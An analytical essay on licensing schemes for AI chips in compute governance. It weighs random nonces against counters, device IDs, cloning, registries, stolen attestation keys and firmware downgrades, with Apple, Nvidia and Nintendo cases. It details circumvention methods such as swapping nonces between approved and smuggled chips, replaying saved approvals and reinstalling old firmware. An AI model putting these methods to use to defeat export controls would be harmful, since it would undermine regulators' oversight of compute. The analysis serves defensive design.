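The attacker would have roughly a one in six million chance of getting even one match, which would enable one block on one chip for the length of one license. Chance matches are therefore not a practical threat to a 128-bit nonce. They would be a threat to a 64-bit nonce, because an attacker with the same collection of licenses would match a given block after about 500,000 attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that takes less than six days.

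### The blocks that use no cryptography

Petrie also considers that someone might break the signature algorithm, perhaps with a quantum computer, and suggests adding blocks that rely on different methods. One version uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into each block's antifuses and shares them with the issuer. The block's nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid license must contain them.

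Each license reveals up to 50 more bits of the secret to the owner. Petrie therefore gives these blocks monthly licenses and assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which leaves some room for restarts. At worst, the owner would then know 5,000 bits, half of the secret. In Petrie's estimate, a typical nonce would require 25 bits that the owner knows and 25 that they don't, so guessing correctly would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts. The block adds a one-second delay to each attempt, so that many attempts would take a little over a year.

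This estimate treats every nonce as typical. In fact, some nonces ask for fewer unknown bits than others, and if each failed attempt brings a new nonce, the attacker benefits from the easy ones. For any one bit, there is a probability of 1/2 that the attacker knows it. Otherwise they guess, and half of those guesses are right. Their chance of getting the bit right is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4, and their chance of getting all 50 right is

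(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷

That means about 1.8 million attempts on average, or 20 days instead of a year.

However, the owner would know less than the assumed half of the secret, because the nonces select bits at random and later licenses reveal some of the same bits as earlier ones. After 100 licenses, the owner would know 1 − (1 − 50/10,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, of the secret. A successful guess would then take about 2.2 years on average. With both corrections, the design is somewhat stronger than Petrie estimated.

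But the result depends heavily on the number of licenses. If frequent restarts raise that number from 100 to 200, the owner learns about 63% of the secret, and a successful guess takes about seven hours. The attacker can also work on all the blocks at once, so enabling 1,000 blocks takes only seven or eight times as long as enabling one. Each success lasts only a month, but that would be well worth a wait of a few days.

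A fairly small change would fix this. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits and the answer to 100 bits leaves the known share of the secret unchanged but squares the chance of a correct guess. An attacker who knew half the secret would then need almost 100,000 years on average, and one who had seen 200 licenses would need about 20 years. The issuer should also stop answering a block after a fixed number of licenses, because each one weakens the secret. A block could also keep the same nonce after a wrong answer, though the attacker might still get a new one by restarting the chip.

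### Repeated, predictable and leftover nonces

The odds of an accidental match assume that all 128 bits are unpredictable. If a faulty generator could produce only a million different nonces, each might still look like a random 128-bit number, but an owner who had saved licenses for 1,000 of them would find a match about once in every 1,000 restarts. A script could run those restarts unattended.

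Predictable nonces are dangerous even if none repeats. An owner who could predict a chip's next 100 nonces could stockpile 100 licenses, which a random challenge should prevent.

Random number generators do fail in real products. *Biased Nonce Sense* reports that in 2012 researchers compromised the keys of 1% of the servers using SSH, a common system for remote login, by searching for repeated nonces. They traced the problem mainly to poor random number generation on low-resource devices. The nonces were secret numbers used to make digital signatures, and repeating one exposes the private key. That harm is different from a replay, but a generator that repeats signature nonces would be just as unreliable for producing a chip's challenges.

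Random number generation is most vulnerable just after power-on. Software generators often gather randomness from unpredictable events in the device, and few of these have occurred by then. *Attacking the Linux PRNG on Android* (Kedmi, 2014) described an attack on phones of the time in which one leaked output, combined with low randomness at start-up, let an attacker work out the generator's internal state. A licensed chip would also need its first nonce soon after start-up.

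Each of Petrie's blocks uses a ring oscillator rather than a software generator. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates whose exact timing varies with electrical noise, and one published version needs only about 70 transistors. Petrie suggests combining several sources with XOR in case an attacker biases one, because the output is unpredictable as long as at least one independent source is. Generators are hard to verify because numbers from a secret formula can pass every statistical test, so an inspector has to examine the circuit as well as its output. Petrie accepts this difficulty and would include some blocks that do not depend on generators.

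A chip can also mishandle a random nonce. If it accepts a license but does not delete the nonce, the same license will work repeatedly until the power goes off. The chip should check and delete the nonce in one step, so that two copies of a license arriving together cannot both pass. It should also keep only one nonce valid at a time. If it created a new nonce on every request and accepted licenses for all of them, its owner could collect hundreds of licenses while the issuer was still willing to sign.

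Even with one open nonce, an owner could build up a reserve inside the chip by loading a license, immediately requesting another, and repeating this for as long as the issuer kept granting them. Under Petrie's rules, each license adds to the block's allowance, with no stated maximum. The issuer could not easily spot the abuse, because an honest owner whose chip had just restarted would also request a new license early. Capping each block's allowance would limit the reserve. If the cap were two days of work, the owner could never have more than two days in the block, plus one license waiting to be loaded.

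### How Apple's approvals became harder to replay

Apple's system for installing iPhone software has had many of these failures. Since the iPhone 3GS, iPhones have needed a signed approval from Apple's server every time the operating system is reinstalled. Apple uses the approvals to keep people from returning to old versions with known bugs, but owners who wanted those versions found that they could save an approval and replay it.

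In the first version of the system, the challenge was always the phone's unique chip ID, so Apple's approval of a given firmware version for a given phone remained usable indefinitely. The developer Jay Freeman (saurik) described the flaw in *Caching Apple's Signature Server* in September 2009. He called replay a "beginner's attack" and noted that Apple had not used even a simple random number to prevent it.

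By then Apple had released version 3.1 and was refusing to approve 3.0. On 15 September, iClarified's *Saurik Creates Signature Server for iPhone 3GS Jailbreakers* (2009) reported that Freeman had set up a server that let owners get around the refusal with saved approvals. Freeman later wrote in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* that the server had tens of millions of device IDs on file. Although Apple's approvals were specific to each phone, one service was still able to collect and replay them on a large scale.

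Apple's fix came with iOS 5. The beta appeared on 6 June 2011, according to Apple's *New Version of iOS Includes Notification Center, iMessage, Newsstand, Twitter Integration* (2011). Three weeks later, The Next Web's *Apple “steps up its game”, new iOS 5 firmware to block downgrades* (2011) reported that the approval now depended on a random value, which would make saved copies useless. The iPhone Dev Team, a group of hackers who had examined the beta, said in a statement carried by Gizmodo's *iOS5 Halts Downgrades and Untethered Jailbreaks* that Apple had always used the separate approval for the phone's radio firmware in much the same way.

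In the improved request described in Apple's *iOS Security* (2012), the phone or the owner's computer sends the server the device's ID, a nonce and a list of measurements, which are short codes computed from the software. The server compares the measurements with the versions it still allows, adds the ID and signs the result. The ID restricts the approval to that phone, and the nonce prevents an attacker from saving the approval and using it later.

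This ended the simple form of replay, but some gaps remained. Older phones still ran their first start-up check under the previous rules, and Apple could not replace that code on phones it had already sold. Another trick worked, as Freeman understood it, because a nonce stayed the same when the software should have changed it. According to The iPhone Wiki's *Prometheus*, some iPhone 5s and iPad Air devices generated the same nonces more than once, so a saved approval could become valid again. *Downgrading iOS* (tihmstar, 2016) presented the underlying technique on 28 December 2016, about five years after the new approvals came into use. He described it as the first method since then that could work without a separate break-in to the phone's software.

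Apple has since done more to protect the nonce. Comments in source code that Apple dates to 2018 describe a defense against an attacker who has an expired approval and knows its nonce. The device stores a random seed where only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can write. It encrypts the seed with a key derived from a device-unique key and computes the nonce from the result. To cancel old approvals, the system marks the nonce as invalid and generates a new one at the next start-up. An attacker who knows the old nonce still cannot make the device use it again. The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce* reports that Apple's T8020 chip and its successors also use a device key when generating the nonce for installing the operating system, and that this makes reuse harder but not impossible.

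Apple needs the stored seed because some of these approvals must survive a restart. AI chip licensing is simpler in this respect because a license has to pass the check only once, so the chip can keep the nonce in working memory and delete it afterwards.

According to *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026), each request still includes a random anti-replay value, which "helps prevent" an attacker from reusing a saved answer. The 2012 description was less cautious and said that the value "prevents" this.

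The Apple case is good evidence that a nonce can stop mass replay, but that it must be implemented carefully. It also suggests that an issuer should require nonces from the start. If a manufacturer put a license check without a nonce into permanent code, a later firmware update might not be able to remove it. AI chips would also be harder to protect than iPhones were, because a company with thousands of smuggled chips could spend far more on an attack than hobbyists who wanted an older operating system.

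### What the round trip costs

A chip that relies on a nonce in working memory must contact the issuer after every power-up. A lawful data center that restarts 10,000 chips for maintenance would need new licenses for all of them before they could work again, even if it had loaded licenses an hour earlier. Apple also requires a network connection to update any device with a chip of its own design, but a phone owner can usually choose when to install an update, whereas a data center cannot choose when its power fails.

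Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kB of nonces, enough for roughly 600 blocks at one 16-byte nonce per block. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB, and one with 10,000 would send 160 kB, which is still trivial for a network. A firmware version with a single nonce per chip would need only 16 bytes plus the device ID.

The issuer has a bigger burden, because in this design it signs a separate license for every block. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licenses a day, would need about 23,000 signatures per second, or about 230,000 with 10,000 blocks per chip. The issuer could manage this with enough machines, but the private key becomes harder to guard as more machines can use it. Instead, the issuer could use a hash tree to combine all of a chip's nonces into one short number, and sign that. Each block would then need some extra circuitry to confirm that its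 nonce was included.

Petrie suggests that licenses should last for days, so that an owner who loses the connection to the issuer has time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. This works for chips that are already running, but not for a chip that has just restarted, because its allowance is zero however long its previous license was. A storm that cut both power and communications could therefore leave a lawful data center idle after its electricity came back.

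The hardest case is an air-gapped site, which is deliberately kept off outside networks. Someone would have to carry the nonces out and the licenses back, and the licenses would be useless if the chips restarted in the meantime. The outgoing file is also a security problem. Random nonces look just like encrypted data, so the site's staff cannot tell by inspecting the file whether it contains anything else. Ten kilobytes is far too little for the parameters of a large AI model but more than enough for passwords and encryption keys. Petrie recognizes that air-gapped data centers may object to the export for this reason.

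### Nonces compared with counters

A nonce must be new but doesn't have to be random. For blocks without a random number generator, Petrie forms the nonce from a unique block ID followed by the number of licenses the block has used. Each new license sets one more antifuse, so a chip with 10,000 such blocks would need about 20 million antifuses for five years of daily licenses. This is feasible only in new hardware. Setting an antifuse also requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that supply. Here too, the block should confirm the new count before it adds the allowance.

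Anyone who knows the ID and the count can calculate this kind of nonce in advance. This helps at an air-gapped site, where the owner could report the IDs once and the issuer could prepare licenses for the next several counts without further data from the chips. The staff could also check the outgoing file, because they would know exactly what it should contain. But predictability also lets an owner stockpile licenses, which a random nonce largely prevents.

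| | Random nonce | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip must store | One open nonce, in working memory | A count that survives power loss and cannot fall |
| Effect of a restart | The chip needs a new license from the issuer | The chip can use the next license in its reserve |
| Licenses signed in advance | Not possible if the nonce is unpredictable | Possible, up to the number the issuer will sign |
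| Data sent out | A nonce for every license | Device or block IDs, once |
| How replay protection fails | The generator repeats itself, or a used nonce stays valid | The owner lowers the count or stops it from rising |
| Limit on lifetime | None | The number of unused fuses, if the count is in fuses |

The choice between random nonces and counters depends mostly on what the issuer wants licensing to do. Random nonces suit an emergency halt, because the owner cannot stockpile licenses that the chips will accept later. If the main goal is to make smuggled chips lose their value within a month or two, counters may be good enough, and they cause less trouble for owners with unreliable connections.

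A designer could also combine the two by adding a random value to a start-up count kept in fuses. The count would keep an old nonce from returning after a restart even if the random number generator repeated itself, and the random value would make it hard to request licenses for future start-ups. Petrie instead proposes putting different kinds of blocks on the same chip, so that an attacker has to defeat both the random number generators and the counters. But the lawful owner's chip would then need to contact the issuer after every restart and would also use up an antifuse in each counter block with every license.

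## Can one license run many chips?

A counter stops a chip from using the same license twice, but it doesn't stop other chips from using that license. If a license didn't specify a chip, an owner could load one file on thousands of chips, and each would accept it because its own record would show no earlier use. Petrie therefore puts a device ID in every license. A random nonce also defeats simple copying, because a second chip requires a different number. However, the owner may still be able to get the issuer to sign a license for the wrong chip.

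"Cloning" can mean any of three attacks on this arrangement, and they call for different defenses:

| What the owner copies | What the attack requires | What the owner gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The license file | Only the file | The license runs on every chip that doesn't check whom it is for | A device ID in the signed text, which the chip compares with its own |
| The device ID | A way to change the ID that a second chip reads | The second chip passes as the first whenever it checks a license | An ID that nobody can rewrite |
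| The secret identity key | A way to read the key out of the chip, or a copy kept at the factory | Another device can pose as the chip to a distant issuer | A key that never leaves the chip |

Copying a file takes no skill, so a scheme that relied on counters without device binding would fail almost at once. Copying an ID is harder, but how much harder depends on where the chip reads it. In commercial software, a node-locked license ties a program to one computer, often by naming the address of its network card or the serial number of its disk. The program gets that number from the operating system, which the customer controls and can alter to return a different one. That may be good enough for a vendor who can sue its customers, but a licensed AI chip should read its ID from its own circuits and never from the host computer.

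The ID should also be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. If it were in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, a workshop could swap that chip without touching the processor. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centers, so board work on that scale is realistic. They mention a defense in which components compare identifiers and stop working if the combination is new.

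### Why the ID can be public

Each chip compares the license's ID with its own, so knowing chip A's ID doesn't let an owner use chip A's license on chip B. The IDs can therefore be public, as long as owners can't change them. In the simplest arrangement Petrie describes, owners collect their chips' IDs and email them to the regulator.

The owner can report a chip's ID by email because a false ID doesn't help them. If they report chip A's ID but plan to run chip B, the license they receive fails on chip B. But the email doesn't show whether chip A is still in the owner's building or has used its earlier licenses. To learn that, the issuer needs evidence from the chip itself, and an ID isn't enough because anyone can repeat it. The chip has to hold a secret key. The issuer sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the issuer checks the signature against the public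 key on file for that chip.

In the thread *GPU authenticity* on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer doubted that two H100 cards were genuine because of an unexpected warranty sticker, although the product ID was correct. Every card of one model has the same product ID, and a counterfeiter can copy even a unique serial number, so neither proves that a card is genuine. A respondent recommended the chip's cryptographic attestation, which requires a compatible Intel or AMD processor and several pieces of software, and said that success would establish authenticity "to a degree of certainty".

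Copying a chip's key also has different effects from copying its ID. O'Gara and colleagues consider an owner who reads the private key out of one chip and loads it onto another. The second chip can then answer location checks from an approved site while the first works somewhere else. But the second chip still won't accept the first chip's licenses, as long as it checks them against its own fixed ID. If the owner instead changed the second chip's ID to match the first's, it would accept the first chip's licenses but could not sign as the first chip.

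### Where a chip's identity comes from

A manufacturer can write an ID into fuses at the factory. The owner can't clear those fuses but might be able to set more of them, which could, for example, change an ID of 0101 to 0111. A chip can prevent this by permanently locking the fuses once the ID is written. It can also store each bit as a pair of fuses, with 01 for zero and 10 for one. Setting another fuse then produces 11, which the chip rejects. A 64-bit ID stored this way takes 128 fuses, which is manageable in a new design but a lot for an existing chip with few unused fuses.

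For chips that have secure permanent memory but no unique ID, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it there. The number must be long enough. If a million chips each chose a 32-bit ID, the expected number of matching pairs would be

(10⁶)² ÷ 2 ÷ 2³² ≈ 116

With 64-bit IDs, the chance that any two chips share one is about one in 37 million. A more serious problem is that only the owner sees the ID at first, so the issuer cannot look it up in the factory's records, and an owner who reports 120 IDs may have only 100 chips. The memory also has to resist state restoration, or the owner could copy one chip's contents, including its ID, to all the others. If the owner could erase the memory, a chip the issuer had barred could return under a new ID.

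Each Nvidia H100 already has a unique secret key that identifies it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues for the 2026 MLSys conference, uses patents, published software and the team's own experiments to reconstruct how the chip protects this key. Nvidia burns the key into fuses during manufacturing, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. A certificate traceable to Nvidia authenticates the key, and software that checks the chip can query an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked the certificate. Much of the firmware is closed, so the paper's account of which processor does what is partly inference.

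The risk of cloning also depends on where the manufacturer generates the key. O'Gara and colleagues prefer a chip that generates its own key pair and releases only the public key, which goes into a registry. The manufacturer can instead create the key outside the chip, copy it in, and delete the original. If the factory failed to delete its copies, a thief who stole them could clone the identities of a whole production run without opening any chips.

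A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences instead of storing it. For example, it can use which memory cells tend to start up as 0 and which as 1. These readings vary a little with temperature and age, so the chip needs error correction to get the same key each time. Even if the circuit is impossible to copy, an attacker who obtained the key could use it elsewhere. Ansari reports that PUFs for chip identification still need research on both security and feasibility. O'Gara and colleagues are more interested in PUFs built into a protective enclosure, where opening the enclosure changes the key. They note that PUFs based on memory cells don't protect the rest of the chip in this way.

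| Source of identity | Can it prove itself to a distant issuer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ID in fuses | No | The owner may be able to set more bits unless the design prevents it |
| Random ID written at first start-up | No | The issuer has no factory record of it |
| Secret key in fuses | Yes | One successful extraction allows unlimited copies of that identity |
| PUF | Yes, if the chip derives a key from it | Noisy readings, and little evidence yet on AI chips |

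*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a newer way to identify individual GPUs, which relies on small differences in memory timing and needs no help from the manufacturer. The method is designed for customers who rent consumer cards and want to confirm which machine they are using. It looks less suitable for licensing, because the chip's owner would control the software that takes the measurements and might substitute timings recorded from another chip.

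For licensing alone, a fixed ID in fuses is the best of these choices, because it leaves no secret to steal. A secret key is worth adding if the issuer also wants evidence about the chip's location or past use.

### Getting a license for the wrong chip

Suppose a company owns 200 identical chips. The issuer has approved 100 of them, and the company obtained the other 100 from smugglers. Each license lasts a day and contains a random nonce but no ID. For simplicity, each chip produces one nonce at a time.

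The company collects a nonce from each smuggled chip and sends all 100 to the issuer, claiming they came from the approved chips. The issuer can't tell which chip produced a random number, so it signs them. The smuggled chips run because their licenses contain the right nonces and valid signatures. The replay protection has worked, since each license works only once and on only one chip, but the issuer has enabled 100 chips it never approved.

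The company can then ask for licenses for the approved chips too, saying they have just restarted, which is a normal reason to ask again. If the issuer agrees, all 200 chips run on an approval for 100.

Signing the nonce together with a fixed device ID closes this gap. The chip accepts a license only if the nonce matches the one in its memory and the ID matches its own. Take one approved chip, A, and one smuggled chip, B:

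| ID in the request | Nonce in the request | If the issuer signs only the nonce | If the issuer signs the nonce and ID together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From A | Runs A | Runs A |
| A | From B | Runs B | Runs neither chip |
| B | From B | Issuer refuses | Issuer refuses |

In the middle row, chip B rejects the license because it contains A's ID, and chip A rejects it because it contains B's nonce. The issuer doesn't need to detect the lie, because neither chip accepts the resulting license. This defense requires each chip to have an ID that the owner cannot change, but it doesn't require a secret on the chip. One signature must cover both the ID and the nonce. If the issuer signed them separately, the owner could combine the ID from one license with the nonce from another.

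This is a standard rule of protocol design. Abadi and Needham, in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, proposed principles that would have prevented many published errors. One of them, as quoted in a 2015 blog post of the same title, is that a message should explicitly name any party whose identity is essential to the message's meaning.

Petrie's 2025 design, which puts thousands of security blocks on each chip, does not appear to follow the rule in its main variant. Petrie describes a license that is "valid for that specific nonce", and the nonce is purely random. The requests probably travel through the chip's owner. The paper's list of attacks covers reuse of a license but not this substitution, and it leaves open how an issuer decides which requests to approve. The weakness is therefore inferred from the published design, and no chip exists to test it on. An issuer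 might also add some other check on where the nonces came from.

Some of Petrie's alternative blocks would stop the substitution. The counter-based blocks include a unique block ID in their nonce, so the ID is part of the signed text. Others share a secret with the issuer. If every secret is different, as Petrie recommends, an answer computed for a block on chip A will fail on chip B. A chip that mixed these blocks with the main type would be at least partly protected. Petrie also suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a stolen key. That would prevent an owner from using one batch's licenses on another, but swaps within a batch would still work.

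Omitting the device ID has a practical advantage. The main variant's public keys are part of the circuit pattern, so the factory can make every chip identical. A device ID differs from chip to chip, so the factory must write it after the pattern is fixed. Giving each of 10,000 blocks its own copy of a 64-bit ID would take 640,000 antifuses per chip, far fewer than the 20 million that the counter-based blocks would need. Sharing one copy among several blocks would reduce the number further, but a shared copy would be a more attractive target for physical tampering. Adding the ID seems worthwhile to close the gap.

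Petrie's earlier firmware design has a similar ambiguity. Its normal licenses name a device, but for the fallback, used on chips without secure memory, Petrie specifies only that the request contains some random data. Anyone who implements the fallback should keep the device ID in it.

The chip could instead prove where the nonce came from by signing it with a secret key. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a machine-specific key against relay attacks, a closely related problem in which someone presents valid evidence from one machine as evidence about another. Two protected programs on the same machine derive the same key. One encrypts the nonce and the other decrypts it, and a match shows that both programs are on that machine. This is useful when the verifier is far away, but a licensed chip has an easier task because it both receives the license and decides whether to accept it.

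### What a quota catches

An issuer that signs bare nonces could limit the damage by capping the number of licenses it signs for each company. If the company has 100 approved chips and licenses last a day, the cap might be 100 licenses a day. The company then couldn't run all 200 chips continuously, but it could still choose which 100 to run. It could buy cheap, older chips, get them approved, leave them switched off, and use their licenses on newer smuggled ones, as long as both models accept the same issuer's key.

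A strict quota would also hurt honest owners, because every restart wastes part of a license. If the issuer allowed 10% extra to cover the waste, an owner whose chips rarely restarted could use the surplus to run about ten smuggled chips.

Whether a quota is good enough depends on the scheme's purpose. A quota roughly limits how many chips each owner can run, which may be enough for an agreement on total computing power. But it doesn't make smuggled chips worthless, because a company with idle approved chips could rent out its quota by registering nonces emailed from a data center in another country. The smuggled chips there would keep most of their value, less the rent.

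Quotas are even weaker for licenses that contain neither a nonce nor a device ID. The issuer could sign one file a day, and the owner could copy it to all 200 chips.

### How a registry notices duplicates

Ansari thinks a registry that tracks each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction is achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced types of chip as of 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a version in which owners must report when they acquire, transfer or decommission a chip. Neither work explains how a registry would catch two chips with the same ID, but its operator could look for an ID that appears in requests from two owners, belongs to a chip reported destroyed, matches no chip the factory made, or uses licenses faster than one chip could.

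The last sign appears only if each copy needs its own license. If the company in the example manages to give each smuggled chip the ID of an approved one, and the licenses rely on a counter, it can load each license file on both the approved chip and its copy. The issuer then receives the expected 100 requests a day for 100 IDs, and the registry shows no irregularities even though 200 chips are running.

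When random nonces are signed together with IDs, the two chips in a pair have the same ID but different nonces. Each chip needs its own license, so the issuer receives 200 requests a day for 100 IDs. The company would have to explain why all its chips seemed to restart daily. This is a good reason to use nonces with IDs even if the IDs are very hard to change, because the extra requests make shared IDs visible.

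A registry can still miss duplicates if the owner is careful. If an approved chip breaks and the owner doesn't report it, a copy can use its ID and request licenses at a normal rate. Two copies that each run half the time would also look like one chip in constant use. An inspector who counts the chips in the building could detect the first method, but only if they also test whether the chips work.

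If two chips use the same ID, the issuer can't tell from the ID alone which is the original. If it refused licenses to both, anyone who learned a competitor's public IDs could get the competitor's chips shut down by sending false requests. When an unexpected second request arrives, the issuer should therefore require an inspection or a signature made with the chip's secret key before refusing a license.

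The registry also depends on chips needing a license to run, and chips that predate the licensing scheme can run without a license or a cloned identity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers could add older, unregistered hardware to a training run and exceed a legal limit on computing power without the regulator's knowledge.

### What extracted identity keys have already shown

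Many modern processors have a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area meant to keep a program's data safe even from the computer's operator. The processor uses a secret key to sign attestation reports, which a remote customer relies on to confirm that the protection is on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted these keys from Intel server processors that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, by observing memory traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

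Only extracting the key requires a physical attack. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign false reports for programs that had no TEE protection, and those reports passed as genuine. The key can also be copied to another computer without further hardware work.

The attack also indirectly affected Nvidia's GPU attestation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that stolen keys could be used to "compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing", Nvidia's system for protecting work on its GPUs. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, which is much like submitting chip B's nonce under chip A's name. The GPU report was authentic but described the wrong machine, and the forged Intel report hid the mismatch. The researchers do not report extracting the secret key from an Nvidia GPU.

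The result shows the risk of letting the host computer vouch for the AI chip in a licensing scheme, because the owner controls the host and now has a cheap way to attack the host's keys. It is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to extract the key from the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal connections. A licensing scheme could not exclude them as easily, since the owner has the chip and a strong motive to attack it.

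A stolen identity key would do less harm in a scheme that gives each chip its own key and records it in a registry. Thousands of devices could use one stolen key if the issuer accepted a signature from any genuine chip without checking which one. Tying each signature to one registered chip would limit the thief to one identity, and a hundred devices using it would soon attract attention. A license naming that chip would still fail on any chip with a different fixed ID. The stolen key would mainly let the thief forge evidence, such as a report that a chip was in an approved building or had used up its old licenses.

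Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that some operators are already adopting: verifying that a machine is in a trusted data center or, more strictly, accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Both provide information that a signature cannot. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post on the same weaknesses, distinguishes proof of what software a machine is running from proof of who physically holds it. A chip stolen from an approved data center keeps its genuine ID and key, so the issuer will keep approving requests in its name until somebody reports the theft.

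## Can a chip be returned to firmware that does not check licenses?

Counters, nonces and device IDs protect a license only while the chip is running firmware that checks it. An owner who can return the chip to a release from before licensing doesn't need to copy, replay or forge a license, because the old firmware doesn't check for one. Petrie's hardware security blocks would mostly avoid this problem, but no existing chip has them. A licensing scheme delivered by firmware depends heavily on whether the chip rejects old firmware that its manufacturer signed.

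### Why secure boot accepts old firmware

Suppose firmware version 7 has no license check and version 8 adds one. If an owner reinstalls version 7, secure boot accepts it, because the manufacturer's signature on that file remains valid after version 8 is released.

The manufacturer could revoke the key that signed version 7. Nvidia's manual for one of its data center switch systems gives an example of a component with 64 key slots, of which 57 are revoked and seven still allowed. But revoking a key blocks every release signed with it, good or bad, and the slots eventually run out. The usual defense against a downgrade is the stored minimum version, which can rise but not fall. The rule is:

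start the firmware only if its version ≥ the stored minimum

| Stored minimum | Version 7 (no license check) | Version 8 (license check with a bug) | Version 9 (bug fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| 8 | Refused | Starts | Starts |
| 9 | Refused | Refused | Starts |

A chip that leaves the factory with firmware version 7 and a minimum allowed version of 7 is in the top row. Installing version 8 doesn't move it to the next row, because the minimum is still 7. Until the minimum is raised to 8, the owner can reinstall version 7 and run the chip without a license.

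Suppose someone discovers a bug in version 8 that lets an owner skip the license check, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 9. A chip whose minimum allowed version is 8 will still start version 8, so an owner who has installed version 9 can reinstall version 8 and use the bug. To prevent this, the chip's minimum must be raised to 9.

Petrie suggests asking owners to raise the minimum when they first install the new firmware. It would be safer for the firmware to raise it automatically after starting successfully, since a dishonest owner would skip a separate step.

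An automatic increase has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs version 9. The issuer could press owners to update by writing a required firmware version into each license. A chip running version 8 as designed would then halt until its owner updated it. With weekly licenses, the fix would reach honest owners within about a week, plus the length of any spare licenses. The requirement would not stop an owner who already knows how to use the bug, because their chip no longer needs a license.

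The fix therefore has to reach a chip before its owner learns of the bug. But releasing the fix can reveal the bug, because anyone who compares versions 8 and 9 can see what the manufacturer changed. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware files so that only the chip can read them, which would make the comparison harder.

### Chips already in use

A firmware update can add license checks only to chips whose owners install it. A chip running version 7, with a minimum allowed version of 7, will keep working without a license for as long as its owner doesn't install the update, and the issuer has no way to update it remotely.

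Petrie would use the law to compel updates if possible. Otherwise, the US government could make the update a condition of keeping a "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These conditions would probably persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year and wants repairs. They would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty and doesn't buy chips lawfully, so retrofitting would mainly reach the owners who concern regulators least.

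Raising the minimum firmware version would still have some value, because lawful owners don't always keep their chips. If a cloud company had raised the minimum to 8 before its chips were stolen or sold to a buyer who shouldn't have them, the new holder could not return them to version 7.

The manufacturer has much more control over chips it hasn't sold yet, because it can install version 8 and raise the minimum at the factory. Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six, but noted that the details of the chips aren't public. Every chip sold before the firmware is ready may stay outside the scheme. If chips have a working life of three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, most of those chips would be worn out or outdated about three years after the last one shipped. That is a long time if the scheme is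 meant to control the next few generations of AI models.

### How Nvidia's published version check works

Nvidia's clearest public account of a minimum firmware version is *Ratcheting*, part of the documentation for DRIVE, its computers for cars. Each firmware file has a version number inside its signed header, so nobody can raise the number without invalidating the signature. The chip stores the minimum in fuses. If the file's number is too low, the chip stops starting up and either tries an alternate copy of the firmware or enters a recovery mode. If the number is higher than the minimum, the chip starts the firmware, and Nvidia recommends raising the minimum in the fuses to match.

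For Nvidia's own firmware, the minimum version is the sum of a factory level and a field level. Nvidia sets the factory level on its production line, and software can't change it afterwards. Nvidia repeats this rule in the documentation for a newer DRIVE release. The field level can rise after the sale. A chip with a factory level of 3 and a field level of 2 has a minimum of 5, so it rejects version 4.

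Nvidia writes the factory level as an ordinary binary number, so seven fuses can hold any value up to 127. The field level has to rise after the sale, so it uses unary counting, in which each step burns one fuse. The main boot firmware has 32 field fuses, which allow only 32 steps.

For licensing, the field level matters most. If an AI chip had only a factory level, Nvidia could ship new chips with a minimum firmware version of 8, but every chip already sold would accept version 7 forever.

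DRIVE also has two ways to check a firmware file against the minimum version. In a loader-enforced check, the code that loads the firmware reads its version and refuses to start it if the version is below the minimum. In a self-enforced check, the firmware starts running, compares its own version with the minimum recorded in the fuses, and stops if its version is lower.

| Firmware in DRIVE | Does the loader check it? | Does it check itself? |
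|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's main boot and processor firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's Falcon firmware, for smaller controllers | "To be determined" | Yes |
| The car maker's firmware | Yes | No |

A self-enforced check is the weaker defense because it depends on the release that the manufacturer wants to ban. It works only if version 7 already contained the check and has no bug that lets an attacker take over before the check runs. A licensing scheme should require the loader's check for any firmware that could bypass the license.

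Parts of the DRIVE design also assume that the customer wants the protection. The field level can rise only if the car maker has set an opt-in fuse, and only software enforces this condition. If the voltage or temperature is unsuitable for setting fuses, the computer starts anyway and tries again next time. This is sensible for a car, which should start even in the cold. But the owner of a licensed AI chip controls its power and cooling, and may not want the minimum to rise. Firmware that enforces licenses should therefore read the fuses back and accept no license until it confirms that the new minimum is set.

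### Version fuses in a game console

The Nintendo Switch, a game console built around an Nvidia Tegra chip, has used version fuses since its launch in 2017. Some system updates set another fuse. At start-up, the boot software counts the set fuses and stops the console if there are more than there should be for that software version. An owner who has only Nintendo's genuine files can't get around this check by installing an older version of the boot software.

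In 2018, hackers published a flaw in the Tegra's boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first when the chip powers on. The flaw let owners run their own boot software, which could skip the fuse comparison. That software could also run newer versions of the system without setting the corresponding fuses, so owners could still return to older versions. Nintendo later sold corrected consoles, but no update could repair the boot ROM in the millions already sold.

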